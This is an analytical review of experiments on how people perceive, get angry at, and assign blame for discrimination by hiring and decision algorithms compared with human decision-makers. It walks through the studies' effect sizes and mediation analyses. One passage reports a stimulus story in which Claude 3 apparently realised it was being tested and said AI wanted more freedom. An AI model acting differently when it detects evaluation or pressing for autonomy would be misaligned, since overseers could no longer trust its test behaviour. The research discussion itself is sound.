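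The written comments are better evidence that people recognised the bias. At the end of the experiment, participants could comment freely on the predictor. Of the 34 comments on the model that the researchers could classify, eight mentioned unfairness, compared with four of the 44 on the analyst. One participant pointed out that the model never predicted that a woman would repay, regardless of her job, salary or loan history. The comments on the analyst were more tentative ("seemed a bit biased against women"), and two people who had watched the analyst predict that none of the creditworthy women would repay called the analyst fair. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the word "model" stopped people from seeing discrimination.

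People can also judge an AI more harshly than a human when no group is involved. In *How do people react to AI failure*, Jones-Jang and Park (2023) gave 541 American adults one of two stories. In one, a patient died two weeks after brain surgery by a human surgeon or an "AI Robot Doctor". In the other, a jury of twelve people or of AI decided against the participant, who had sued someone for stealing half a million dollars of savings. On a five-point scale, participants rated fairness at an average of 2.72 for the humans and 2.28 for the AI, a *d* of about 0.36.

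Jones-Jang and Park suggest that two beliefs about machines affect this judgement in opposite ways. People expect a machine to perform consistently, so a failure disappoints them more. They also think a machine has less control over outcomes, so they blame it less for a failure. The mediation analysis supported both ideas. Lower ratings of consistency reduced the AI's fairness score by 0.10 points, while lower ratings of control raised it by 0.03.

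But together the two beliefs explain only about a sixth of the 0.44-point gap. Participants also had to judge consistency from a single event, which Jones-Jang and Park acknowledge was difficult. The rest of the gap may partly come from the stories. The human surgeon was a veteran with a Harvard degree, but participants learned nothing about the robot's training, and a robot jury is a stranger idea than an HR program.

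### Comparing an algorithm with oneself

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge's *People see more of their biases in algorithms* looks like further evidence that people see more discrimination in machines. Participants in the nine experiments rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings, according to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. They had relevant information, such as star ratings, and irrelevant information, such as a driver's photograph or a host's name that suggested the host was white or Black.

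Participants then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings. The researchers described a possible bias, for example that guests are less likely to rent from hosts with distinctly African American names, and asked how much it had influenced the ratings. People saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the two sets of ratings were the same. The difference remained when the researchers offered a cash bonus for matching the judgement of another participant who had seen the same ratings.

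But participants saw just as much bias in other people's decisions, and in those of algorithms trained on other people. They were being easy on themselves rather than hard on algorithms. Morewedge's explanation is that people check their own decisions by searching their memory for prejudiced thoughts, and usually find none. They can't do this with anyone else, so they look at the decisions, where a pattern is harder to explain away. They can't see an algorithm's workings either, so they judge it the way they judge other people.

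The experiments therefore don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, who compared an AI with other people rather than with the participants themselves. They do raise a different problem for oversight. A recruiter checking a program that learned from her own past decisions might recognise a bias in its shortlists that she would deny in her own. That would be useful if she acted on it, but she might instead blame the software and conclude that her own judgement is sound.

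Li and colleagues found that an AI has an advantage over other people, but Celiktutan and colleagues found none. The instructions could explain the difference. Participants who have just read that guests avoid hosts with African American names, and who know that an algorithm learned from such guests, have little reason to think the algorithm is neutral.

| Study | What participants judged | What they rated | How the algorithm did |
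|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Decisions in several contexts of discrimination | Discrimination | Less discriminatory than a human |
| Choi and Chao | Unfavourable decisions about themselves | Fairness, lack of bias and impartiality | Fairer than a human (*d* about 0.2 to 0.6) |
| *People see more of their biases in algorithms* | Ratings of drivers and rental listings | Influence of a trait such as race or age | More biased than oneself, but no more than other people |
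| Mok and colleagues | Ten loan predictions, four of them wrong | Fairness | Less fair than a human (*d* = 0.33) |
| Jones-Jang and Park | A fatal operation or a lost lawsuit | Fairness | Less fair than a human (*d* about 0.36) |

### Unfair or discriminatory

The results in the table vary quite closely with the wording of the questions. People rated the algorithm at least as favorably as a human stranger when researchers asked about discrimination, bias or impartiality, but less favorably when they asked only about fairness.

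There are good reasons to expect this. A lender who decided every application by coin toss would be unfair but wouldn't discriminate against any group. A credit model that ignores a sick applicant's explanation for a missed payment is unfair to that applicant, even if it ignores everyone's explanations. As Choi and Chao point out, the same trait can count for an algorithm or against it. Its indifference to circumstances can seem unfair because it looks rigid and impersonal, or fair because it looks consistent and free of prejudice. A question about discrimination directs people's attention to the algorithm's consistency and lack of prejudice, whereas a question about fairness leaves them to weigh both impressions.

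*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (2022) reports people holding both views. In one of its studies, 119 participants compared having an AI or a human decide whether they got a job. They thought the AI was much more impartial (*d* = 0.81), but 77% preferred the human, and they thought their chances were better with the human (*d* = 0.58). One participant explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". It is sensible for applicants to want their charm to count. Although that is a terrible basis for judging whether a procedure is fair, it could easily lower the fairness rating they give an AI.

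Choi and Chao's fairness score combined three ratings, for "fair", "lack of bias" and "impartial". On a standard measure of how closely such ratings agree, which has a maximum of 1, the score reached between 0.82 and 0.91 in the experiments with students and Americans, but only 0.67 and 0.71 in the two with participants from many countries. Those participants seem to have drawn more of a distinction between being fair and being unbiased, though some of them may not have been sure what "impartial" meant.

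Wording can't explain everything, however. Mok and colleagues' participants could write about anything they liked, and they brought up sexism more often about the model than about the analyst. If people are slow to apply the idea of discrimination to a machine, they should have done the opposite. Asking these participants both how fair the predictor was and whether it had discriminated against women would have settled much of this. If the wording of the question is what matters, the same people should have called the model both less fair and less discriminatory than the analyst.

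### Mistakes that people can see

Alternatively, people may trust an algorithm until they see it make an obvious mistake. Mok and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every prediction, and the gap between the model and the analyst appeared only after a prediction turned out wrong. Choi and Chao's participants, who preferred the AI, never learned the right decision.

Jones-Jang and Park's second experiment supports this explanation, though they designed it to test something slightly different. The 599 participants imagined losing a lawsuit or failing to get their dream job after a decision by a human or an AI. Some read that experts had put their chances of success at 97%, and others at 50%. Participants in the 50% group rated the AI and the human about equally fair. Those in the 97% group rated the AI significantly less fair, while ratings of the human were nearly the same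 in both groups.

Jones-Jang and Park take this to mean that people expect perfection from a machine and resent it for falling short. But the 97% was an estimate of the participant's chances, based in the job story on experience and education, not a measure of the AI's reliability. Rejecting an outstanding applicant looks wrong, whereas an applicant with even chances has no particular reason to complain. So the experiment may instead show that people are harder on an AI when its decision is clearly bad.

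Choi and Chao propose another way to reconcile the conflicting results. Earlier research found that applicants reacted better to acceptance by a human than by an algorithm, but reacted similarly to rejection by either. Choi and Chao suggest that applicants care who delivers good news because they stand to gain something, while employees care who delivers bad news because they stand to lose something they have. This doesn't fit the rest of the evidence very well. The participant who sues to recover stolen savings has a great deal to lose, yet in that story the AI was viewed less favorably than the human.

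The explanation from visible mistakes is better, but it is uncomfortable because an overseer rarely sees the right answer. The recruiter doesn't find out how the women the program rejected would have done in the job, so she is more like Choi and Chao's participants than Mok and colleagues'.

### Dislike of automated decisions

Perhaps some participants call an algorithm's decision unfair because they object to machines making that kind of decision at all. This is plausible for courts. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) had 7,651 participants evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had consulted one. The research started from the premise that people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. They could see it that way even without a disparity between groups,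 because a defendant may feel entitled to a hearing before another person, which even the best algorithm can't provide.

This dislike could explain part of the low rating that Jones-Jang and Park's participants gave the robot jury. It doesn't easily explain the whole pattern in their second experiment, where the AI was rated about as well as the human as long as the odds of success were even. Nor does it fit the loan experiment, where ratings of the model and the analyst hardly differed before the first mistake. Participants had seen only a couple of applicants by then, so a modest dislike could have gone undetected. But people with a settled objection to statistical models would probably have rated the model lower from the start.

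People's choices also suggest that they don't simply dislike algorithms. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) ran an online experiment in which either a human or an algorithm decided how to redistribute money. More than 60% of participants chose the algorithm, and concern about biased decisions didn't explain the choice. Yet participants rated human decisions more favourably. So a person who rates an algorithm's decision poorly didn't necessarily oppose using an algorithm.

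### The comparison people have in mind

Researchers usually show each participant only one source label, so participants who rate an AI have no human decision-maker to compare it with. The comparison makes a difference, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, which describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries by Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues. They asked respondents how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring from an AI system and from human recruiters. Half rated the AI first and half rated the humans first.

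People took a more favourable view of AI when they had just thought about human recruiters, and became more critical of human recruiters when they had just thought about AI. Mentioning the alternative seems to remind people of the flaws in human judgement, which helps the AI even though nobody has said how well it works. Stoeckel warns that advocates of AI could exploit this by emphasising the failings of human decision-makers instead of showing that a particular system is fair.

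The order of questions can't explain why Li and colleagues and Mok and colleagues reached opposite results, because it concerns expectations, not reactions to a decision. But it suggests that overseers may be more lenient than participants who see one label. A recruiter whose employer has just introduced a screening program has probably heard that it was introduced because people are biased, so she has the comparison with people in mind every time she opens a shortlist.

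People's judgments of a biased algorithm also depend on their own group. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024) studied 604 people's reactions to one. People of colour saw it as less fair when they themselves were the target of the bias, while white participants showed the opposite pattern. The experiment had no human decision-maker, so it can't show whether labelling the decision-maker an algorithm matters more to one group than another. Celiktutan and colleagues did look at group differences, and found that even participants in the disadvantaged group, such as women or Black participants, saw more bias in an algorithm's ratings than in their own biased ratings.

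### Telling people that algorithms can be biased

If people excuse an algorithm's disparities because they think machines are neutral, telling them otherwise should make them less likely to do so. Jago and Laurin told participants that algorithms learn from human judgements. According to Choi and Chao, these participants no longer preferred to have an algorithm evaluate them when they anticipated discrimination.

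Choi and Chao's last experiment tested a similar warning on participants who imagined that they had failed to get a bonus. An HR manager made the decision in one version and an AI system in another. In a third version, the AI made it and participants also read that such systems can copy the biases of the managers they learn from. Choi and Chao report that participants saw the AI as fairer than the manager only without the warning, and they recommend workshops on AI bias for employees.

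Their figures support this less firmly than they suggest. They report the same coefficient, 0.01, and the same *p*-value whether they compare the AI with the warning to the manager or to the AI without the warning. They appear to have coded the three groups so that each coefficient measures a group's distance from the average of all three, not from another group. If so, the AI without the warning scored 0.14 points above the average, the AI with the warning 0.01 above it, and the manager 0.15 below it. The warning would then have removed 0.13 points of the AI's 0.29-point advantage over the manager. The margin of error on the 0.13 is about 0.2, so the warning may have removed most of the advantage or had no effect.

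Lima and colleagues (2025) also give reason for doubt. In their hiring experiment, explaining to participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no detectable effect. People can understand that a system can inherit bias without concluding that a particular one has. A recruiter, for example, might still attribute the lack of women on a shortlist to the applicant pool.

Celiktutan and colleagues told participants which feature might have caused the bias and which way it was likely to work, then showed them the ratings in which to look for it. Participants saw as much bias in an algorithm as in a stranger. The experiments had no version without this information, so they can't show that it made the difference. Still, an employer who already knows that a program tends to mark down graduates of women's colleges would do better to tell its recruiters that than to remind them that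 AI can be biased.

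## Moral outrage and the wish to punish

A recruiter can agree that a screening program discriminated against women and still not be angry about it. Bigman and colleagues predicted that discrimination by an algorithm would provoke less moral outrage than the same discrimination by a person, and they called this the algorithmic outrage deficit. They tested the prediction in eight experiments and several replications. *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022) reports that the eight experiments had more than 3,900 participants. Psychologists in China have since tested whether people also want to punish an algorithm less. Almost all the comparisons came out as predicted, but the deficit is modest, and the researchers found no deficit on some of the questions that matter most in oversight.

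### How large the deficit is

Seven of the eight experiments compared an algorithm with a person, and the table lists their main results. A positive *d* means participants reacted more strongly to the person. The participant numbers for experiments 4 and 6 include people who read other versions of the story.

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Algorithm | Human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
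| 1. AeonTech story | 230 | Whether the screener discriminated (0–100) | 80.2 | 89.1 | 0.41 |
| 2. AeonTech story | 770 | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61.1 | 73.4 | 0.42 |
| 3. Before and after the news | 458 | Outrage at the company, after the news (0–100) | 64.5 | 60.2 | −0.14, not significant |
| 4. Two companies side by side | 211 | Blame and anger at the company (0–100) | 54.4 | 59.7 | 0.19 |
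| 5. Norwegian technology workers | 155 | Outrage (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| 6. Amazon story | 783 | Outrage (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.28 |
| 8. Lawsuit | 225 | The company's liability for intentional discrimination (0–100) | 49.1 | 66.6 | 0.61 |

The outrage score in experiment 2 averaged responses to three statements about being angry, outraged and disgusted at the screener's "discriminatory actions". The statements referred to the actions rather than the screener because Bigman and colleagues suspected that participants might not see an algorithm as something they could be outraged at. The 12-point gap therefore reflects more than an unwillingness to be angry at an algorithm.

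Five replications used a looser design, in which the HR specialist or the algorithm made the hiring decision. Participants rated how outraged they were and how unjust, immoral and wrong the actions were. The deficit appeared in all five, with *d* at 0.80 and 0.39 for racial discrimination, 0.46 and 0.26 for sex discrimination, and 0.34 for age discrimination. The 0.80 is probably an overestimate, because it came from the smallest sample (122 people), while the largest sample (1,503 people, roughly representative of the UK) produced the 0.26. Weighted by sample size, the average deficit was about a third of a standard deviation.

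In the UK sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. If men and women each made up half the sample, *d* was roughly 0.4 for men and about 0.15 for women, and the women's result just missed significance. Bigman and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and they note that their research concerns observers, not the people who lost out. In Choi and Chao's experiments, the people who lost out favoured the AI, but they had no evidence of discrimination, whereas the British women knew that the algorithm had discriminated against other women.

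People were still outraged by discriminatory algorithms. Their outrage averaged 61 out of 100 in experiment 2, and 6.16 out of 7 among the Norwegian technology workers. Those workers' outrage at the human averaged 6.60, which is so near the top of the scale that the gap could not have been much larger. The stories probably helped to keep outrage high, because each one made the discrimination explicit.

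Two of the results need closer scrutiny because the researchers enlarged their samples after seeing the initial data. Experiment 2 began with 240 people, and the difference in outrage was not significant (*p* = .098). The Amazon experiment began with 480, and the difference between algorithm and human was not significant either (*p* = .115). Both times, Bigman and colleagues publicly registered a plan to recruit more people before doing so.

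Testing twice can raise the false positive rate from a nominal 5% to as much as 10%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by halving the threshold for each test to 2.5%. Both final results are below that threshold, with *p* = .006 in the Amazon experiment and a far smaller value in experiment 2. The disappointing results from the first samples aren't alarming either, because if the true *d* is about a third, samples of that size would fail to detect the effect roughly one time in three.

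### Anger at the company

People may care more about the company that relied on the screener than about the screener itself. In experiment 3, participants first read only that AeonTech used either an algorithm or an HR specialist to screen applications. Before they learned of any bias, their outrage at the company already averaged 23.6 out of 100 for the algorithm and 11.4 for the specialist. They also thought it less acceptable for the algorithm to do the job than for the specialist (*d* = 0.74). After they learned that the screener had systematically marked women down, outrage rose by about 41 points in the algorithm version and 49 in the human version.

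Bigman and colleagues count the smaller rise as support for their theory. Measuring the rise does separate the reaction to discrimination from a general dislike of automated hiring. But they concede that the rise is hard to interpret, because "I am outraged by AeonTech's hiring practices" may have referred to the use of an algorithm before the news and to discrimination after it. The final levels of outrage are easier to interpret. They were slightly higher for the algorithm, but not significantly so, which suggests that automating its hiring didn't spare the company any anger. Participants also thought the two hiring processes were about equally unfair, with average fairness ratings of 18 and 20 out of 100.

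In experiment 4, every participant compared two companies: AeonTech, which screened applicants with an algorithm, and CompSolutions, which used an HR specialist. Some participants read that both companies were in the bottom 5% of the industry for gender equality, and others that both were in the top 5%. Participants directed slightly less blame and anger at AeonTech when both companies ranked at the bottom (a difference of about 5 points), but they also gave it about 9 points less praise when both ranked at the top (41.9 against 50.8).

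Leniency towards machines can't explain why the high-equality company got less praise when it used an algorithm. Bigman and colleagues argue that a good motive makes people warmer just as a bad one makes them angrier, and that an algorithm seems to have neither. But participants also judged the high-equality company more negatively when an algorithm did the screening (28.2 against 20.2), which the researchers hadn't expected. This again looks like a dislike of automated hiring, which would reduce praise whatever people thought about motives. Both high-equality companies had reached that level because their screener "systematically evaluated women more positively" than men, and some participants may have thought this unfair as well.

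A company's choice of algorithm can also provoke condemnation. *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a company used either an accurate algorithm with a gender bias or a fair but less accurate one. The choice affected whether participants would speak well or badly of the company, and their moral emotions towards the company accounted for the effect. None of the experiments included a human decision-maker, so they can't show whether bias provokes less outrage when it comes from an algorithm. They do suggest that people direct their disapproval at the company when they know it chose the biased system over a fairer one.

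### Punishment, liability and repair

People who are angry about discrimination often want someone punished for it. Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, measured this desire in six experiments on discrimination by sex, education, ethnicity and age. Five of them give a direct comparison of averages. Xu and colleagues report *d* for the first two rows of the table, and the other values are calculated from their averages and standard deviations.

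| Experiment and description of the algorithm | Wish to punish the human | Wish to punish the algorithm | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No special description | 5.29 | 4.97 | 0.27 |
| 2. No special description | 5.11 | 4.60 | 0.38 |
| 3. Averaged over high and low belief in free will | 4.59 | 4.17 | 0.28 |
| 4. Has free will | 4.98 | 4.56 | 0.28 |
| 4. Has no free will | 4.98 | 3.94 | 0.74 |
| 6. Human-like | 5.52 | 4.97 | 0.45 |
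| 6. Not human-like | 5.52 | 4.43 | 0.86 |

The first result isn't significant by the usual standard (*p* = .073), and the third barely is (*p* = .047). The experiments were small, with about 170 to 200 participants each, but together their results point fairly consistently to a deficit of around 0.3 standard deviations, which is close to the average for outrage. The deficit grew to about three quarters of a standard deviation or more only when the researchers stressed that the algorithm lacked free will or human qualities.

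Asking people whether they want to punish an algorithm is odd because a program doesn't suffer from a fine or a reprimand. A participant might give a low rating because punishing software seems pointless, but still want the company to stop using it immediately.

The lawsuit experiment has a similar problem. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that a group of rejected women were suing AeonTech under Title VII, the US law against job discrimination. The men rated the company less liable when an algorithm had done the screening than when a person had (49 points versus 67). But they had also read that this kind of lawsuit requires proof of "intentional prejudice", and the statements they rated were all about intent. Men who followed the instructions and thought the algorithm had no prejudice should have been more reluctant to find the company liable. The experiment doesn't show how they would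 have judged a disparate-impact claim, in which the women wouldn't have to prove intent. And since the researchers recruited only men, who had the larger outrage deficit in the UK sample, women might have shown a smaller gap.

Questions about remedies are closer than outrage to what an overseer has to decide. In the Norwegian experiment, employees of five companies that make financial and business technology imagined that either Mr. Davie, an HR specialist, or a program called COMPNET had controlled the hiring of engineers at their own company for two years and had penalised any résumé containing the word "women's". They then said how worried they would be and whether the company should fire Mr. Davie (or discard COMPNET), apologise publicly, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women. Bigman and colleagues found no significant difference between the Mr. Davie and COMPNET groups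 on any of these questions, although the COMPNET group was less outraged.

People may be less willing to fix an algorithm's discrimination than a person's, even though the experiment did not detect a difference. With 155 participants, it had an 80% chance of detecting one only if *d* was about 0.45 or more. The deficit in outrage was 0.34, so the experiment could easily have missed an equally large deficit in the wish for remedies.

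In a recent, less encouraging replication, *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (2026), Hu, Li and colleagues gave 176 Chinese participants three stories about companies. One company screened out graduates of less prestigious universities, another laid off mostly people over 35, and a third promoted almost no women. The decision-maker was either a human resources manager or an AI program. An earlier version of the paper, *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* (2025), describes the materials. Participants answered 15 questions, which the researchers grouped into moral cognition (what they thought), moral emotion (what they felt) and moral behaviour (what they would do).

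Participants judged the AI somewhat less harshly than the manager, reacted with much less emotion and were much less inclined to respond. On seven-point scales, cognition averaged 5.18 for the manager and 4.68 for the AI, a *d* of about 0.5. The averages were 5.32 and 4.24 for emotion and 5.15 and 4.00 for behaviour, each a *d* of about 0.8. All the behaviour was hypothetical, and Hu and colleagues adapted their questions partly from the punishment research, so the answers may again reflect doubts about the point of punishing a program.

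In two of this experiment's three stories, an independent audit had found the fault. In the promotion story, participants learned only that far more women than men had applied and that almost everyone promoted was a man, so they had to work out for themselves that this was discrimination. The gap in emotion was 1.11 points in that story, compared with 1.18 in the education story and 0.95 in the age story. The gap therefore doesn't seem to depend on an auditor's verdict, although participants still didn't have to find the disparity themselves.

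### Whether a missing motive explains the deficit

According to Bigman and colleagues, discrimination makes people angry partly because they see ill will behind it, and they see less ill will in an algorithm. In experiment 1, agreement with statements such as that the screener was sexist or disliked women averaged 72 out of 100 for the HR specialist and 54 for the algorithm (*d* = 0.69). Participants also thought the algorithm was much more objective (*d* = 1.04). In a variant of this experiment, 216 people explained the discrimination in their own words, and two coders recorded whether each explanation appealed to prejudice or to data. Participants again cited prejudice less for the algorithm (*d* = 0.74), so the first result wasn't just a product of the researchers' leading statements. Even so, an average of 54 is high enough to suggest that participants didn't think algorithms were incapable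 of prejudice.

Motive and intention are different. A manager who rejects women because he believes customers prefer men intends to reject women, but he may not dislike them. In experiment 2, participants saw the algorithm's discrimination as both less intentional and less prejudiced. When Bigman and colleagues included both beliefs in one mediation analysis, beliefs about motive accounted for about 10.6 points of the outrage gap and beliefs about intention for 4.1. These add up to more than the full gap of 12.3 points, so they are rough estimates, but they suggest that both beliefs matter. Li and colleagues similarly found that people infer fewer bad intentions from an AI's decisions.

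Mediation is weak evidence about causes, so two experiments were designed to change the motive directly. In the Amazon experiment, one group read nothing about who had made the hiring program. A second group read that it came from a company run by men, with a reputation as a hostile workplace for women. A third group read that it came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally. The program's discrimination was the same in every version.

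| Who discriminated | Prejudiced motive (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human HR specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, maker not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

In the table, outrage rises and falls with perceived motive, and the outrage deficit disappeared when the program's maker was sexist. This is the best evidence for the theory, but it has a weakness that Bigman and colleagues acknowledge. Anger at a company that underpays women may affect people's answers about its program. Describing the company as sexist also makes it more plausible that somebody built in the bias on purpose.

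Experiment 7 avoided this problem by never mentioning the programmers. All 737 participants read about the same discriminatory algorithm, but half were told it was a tool that computes which features predict good performance, and half that it was "just like a human being", with its own tastes and opinions. The human-like description raised perceived motive, as intended, from 46 to 60 out of 100 (*d* = 0.43). Outrage was nearly the same for the tool (52.1) and the human-like algorithm (51.8), although it should have risen too if motive drives outrage.

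Bigman and colleagues think that two effects cancelled each other out. In their mediation analysis, the extra motive added about 9 points of outrage, while something else about the human-like description removed about 9. Citing earlier research, they suggest that people are more trusting and forgiving of machines that resemble us.

A simpler explanation is that the rise in motive didn't raise outrage at all, so there was no 9-point increase for forgiveness to cancel. The 9 points come from multiplying the 13-point rise in motive by 0.68, the number of points by which outrage was higher for each extra point of motive. But that 0.68 reflects a correlation between two ratings by the same people, and it may exist mainly because angry people attribute worse motives. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.2, so it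 is hard to dismiss as too small.

The Chinese experiments did find an effect of human-like descriptions. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, participants wanted to punish the algorithm less than the human, but describing the algorithm as human-like closed half of that gap, and describing it as having free will closed 60%. People who tend to see human qualities in nonhuman things showed no significant gap even without such descriptions. Participants wanted to punish the human more than the algorithm only when their belief in free will was high.

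Hu and colleagues found a similar effect with a story about a chatbot. Before reading about a discriminatory hiring system, some participants read a news-style story in which Claude 3, a language model from Anthropic, seemed to realise that it was being tested and said that AI wanted more freedom. Others read a short history of machines. The overall moral response to the AI's discrimination was 4.79 after the history and 5.30 after the chatbot story. For a human manager, the response was about the same after either text (5.60 and 5.51). In a parallel experiment, a text about AI systems with emotions raised the response to the AI from 4.11 to 4.89.

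These results conflict with experiment 7, which found no effect among 737 people, and it isn't obvious which to believe. The Chinese researchers measured punishment, or a mixture of judgement, feeling and behaviour, whereas Bigman and colleagues measured outrage alone. A human-like machine might seem a more sensible target for punishment without making anyone angrier. The newer results also have limitations, so they don't clearly refute experiment 7. The comparison with the Claude 3 story involved only 58 people in each AI group, and participants rated whether AI can think just before they read about the discrimination, which may have revealed the experiment's purpose.

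The explanations may also overlap, since prejudiced motive, free will, and the abilities to think and feel are all parts of having a mind. In a survey of 376 people, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between how much participants thought a decision-maker could think and how much they thought it could feel. A correlation that high makes it hard to tell which belief explains people's reactions.

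In another of their experiments, one group read that AI can be objective and fair because its decisions are transparent and traceable, and then read about the hiring system. These participants condemned the discrimination more strongly than a control group did (4.85 against 3.55), although people who excuse algorithms for seeming neutral should have become more lenient. Perhaps discrimination by an algorithm seems worse to people who have been told to expect fairness. However, the control group's average was far below the 4.79 and 4.11 for the same story in the earlier experiments. The control text, which presented AI as a product of technical development, may have lowered condemnation. No group in this experiment judged a human, so it can't show that the deficit went away.

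The deficit doesn't seem to come from ignorance about AI either. The Norwegian workers rated their own knowledge of AI compared with the average Norwegian's. Those one standard deviation above the group's average were about 0.9 points less outraged by COMPNET than by Mr. Davie on the seven-point scale, while those one standard deviation below it reacted almost identically to the two. People who know more about AI may be surer that a program has no feelings about women. But people who claim to know a lot about AI may just like it more, and this was the only one of Bigman and colleagues' eight experiments that they didn't register in advance.

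### Whether less outrage is a mistake

Bigman and colleagues say they "do not argue that the algorithmic outrage deficit is irrational or a bias", and add that algorithms may be less likely than people to discriminate unfairly. That would be a good reason to prefer algorithms in general, but it is a poor reason to be less outraged by this screener, because participants knew it had systematically marked women down.

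A better defence of the weaker outrage is that anger at a wrong ordinarily depends on the wrongdoer's attitude as well as the damage. A woman misses out on a job whether a manager loses her application through carelessness or throws it away because she is a woman, but most of us would be angrier about the second case and wouldn't think that a mistake. If a program has no attitude towards women, some of what makes discrimination outrageous is missing. On this view, the outrage people still feel needs explaining. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) conjectures that people become outraged about biased AI because they treat the systems as "ersatz moral agents", which makes the systems seem more like people than they are.

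Bigman and colleagues note that algorithms may also be easier to correct than people. A company can change a program, but a prejudiced manager may stay prejudiced however much training they get. If people are calmer because they expect a quick repair, their calm is reasonable as long as the repair happens. But repairs can fail, as Amazon's attempt to fix its recruiting tool did.

Weaker outrage at biased algorithms could be harmful, because outrage moves people to punish unfair behaviour and to act together against it, and the prospect of outrage deters others. If a company replaces a prejudiced manager with a program that has learned from his decisions, the shortlists stay the same but the anger falls by a third of a standard deviation, which gives the company an incentive to make the switch. Bigman and colleagues warn that blaming the algorithm could protect a company's reputation while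 making discrimination feel more permissible. But their experiment on anger at the company suggests that this protection is unreliable, because participants resented the use of an algorithm at all.

A program's lack of prejudice also doesn't mean that the people who built and ran it are blameless. Someone chose to train it on ten years of résumés from men, and someone may have ignored the first complaint. Participants in the Amazon experiment were less outraged when the program came from a company that treated women well, even though it penalised the same women for the same word. The company's good reputation is evidence that nobody meant any harm, but not that anybody checked the program for bias.

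People may shift some of their condemnation from an individual AI to AIs as a group. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants judged an AI that had acted immorally less harshly than a person who had done so, but they then thought worse of AIs in general. One person's immorality did not lower their view of humanity. Generalizing from one AI could be sensible if many systems share the same data and design. But it does little for oversight, because a recruiter who vaguely distrusts AI still has to decide whether anything is wrong with a particular shortlist.

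One part of the results does look like a plain mistake. The discrimination score in experiment 1 averaged three statements, and two of them were only about whether the screener treated people differently according to their sex. Participants had just read that it did. Someone who thinks discrimination requires a motive could fairly reject the third statement, that the screener "discriminated against women", but not the other two. If the third statement alone accounted for the 9-point gap in the average, its own gap would have been about 27 points, which is unlikely given how closely the answers to the three statements agreed. So the word "algorithm" probably made some people less willing to affirm a fact they had been given, which no theory of moral responsibility justifies.

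An overseer's anger matters less than whether she wants the biased output stopped. Punishment can reasonably depend on motive, but repair shouldn't, because the rejected women need the shortlist corrected whatever caused the bias. So, given the results on punishment, people could still be less angry about biased algorithms but just as determined to fix them. The Norwegian workers' answers fit this hopeful reading, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

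## How blame is divided between the system, its developer and its user

People can be outraged that women lost out on jobs before deciding who is to blame. If an HR specialist marks women down, the specialist is the obvious person to blame. If a program does it, people can blame the program, its developer, the company that uses it, or all three. Researchers who measured outrage mostly asked about one target at a time, usually the screener. A milder reaction to an algorithm could therefore mean that people minded the discrimination less, or that they held somebody else responsible.

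*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) describes three competing philosophical accounts of blame. For Peter Strawson, blame is a set of emotional responses, much like outrage. For Thomas Scanlon, it is a change in how we relate to people whose attitudes fall short of what we expect, so there seems little point in blaming something that has no attitudes. For David Shoemaker, blame signals a commitment to shared norms, and a person could send that signal by blaming a machine. Lima and colleagues did not define the word for participants because they wanted them to use it as they normally do. Some participants may therefore have disagreed about blaming a machine because they understood blame differently.

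### Discriminatory reasons

The three experiments had 1,153 American participants in total. In the first, 209 people read about Systemy, a technology firm whose AI system rejects Taylor, a junior software developer. The rejection email gave no reason, an innocent reason (Taylor lacked the necessary experience) or a discriminatory one (Taylor is a woman). Participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and its user (Systemy) each deserved.

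The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 people, were set in an imaginary hospital. An AI system classified an emergency patient as non-critical, and the patient waited eight hours. Participants again read either no reason for the classification, an innocent one (no pre-existing conditions) or a discriminatory one. Some read that the patient then saw a doctor and received medication, and others read that the patient died. In the third experiment the patient was either a woman or an African American person, with symptoms of a heart attack or kidney failure.

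The table shows the average blame on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme).

| Experiment | Reason for the decision | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hiring | None | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| 1. Hiring | Innocent | 2.68 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| 1. Hiring | Discriminatory | 3.18 | 5.25 | 5.07 |
| 2. Hospital | None | 3.62 | 4.27 | 4.74 |
| 2. Hospital | Innocent | 3.04 | 3.96 | 4.54 |
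| 2. Hospital | Discriminatory | 3.71 | 4.96 | 5.06 |
| 3. Hospital | None | 3.05 | 3.88 | 4.65 |
| 3. Hospital | Innocent | 3.19 | 4.02 | 4.69 |
| 3. Hospital | Discriminatory | 3.17 | 4.88 | 4.93 |

Participants judged the discriminatory decisions much less fair and blamed the people behind them more. A discriminatory reason raised blame of the developer by a Cohen's *d* of about 0.6 compared with an innocent reason, and blame of the user by about 0.3, averaged over the three experiments and weighted by size. Both effects were largest in the hiring experiment, at roughly 0.9 for the developer and 0.7 for the user.

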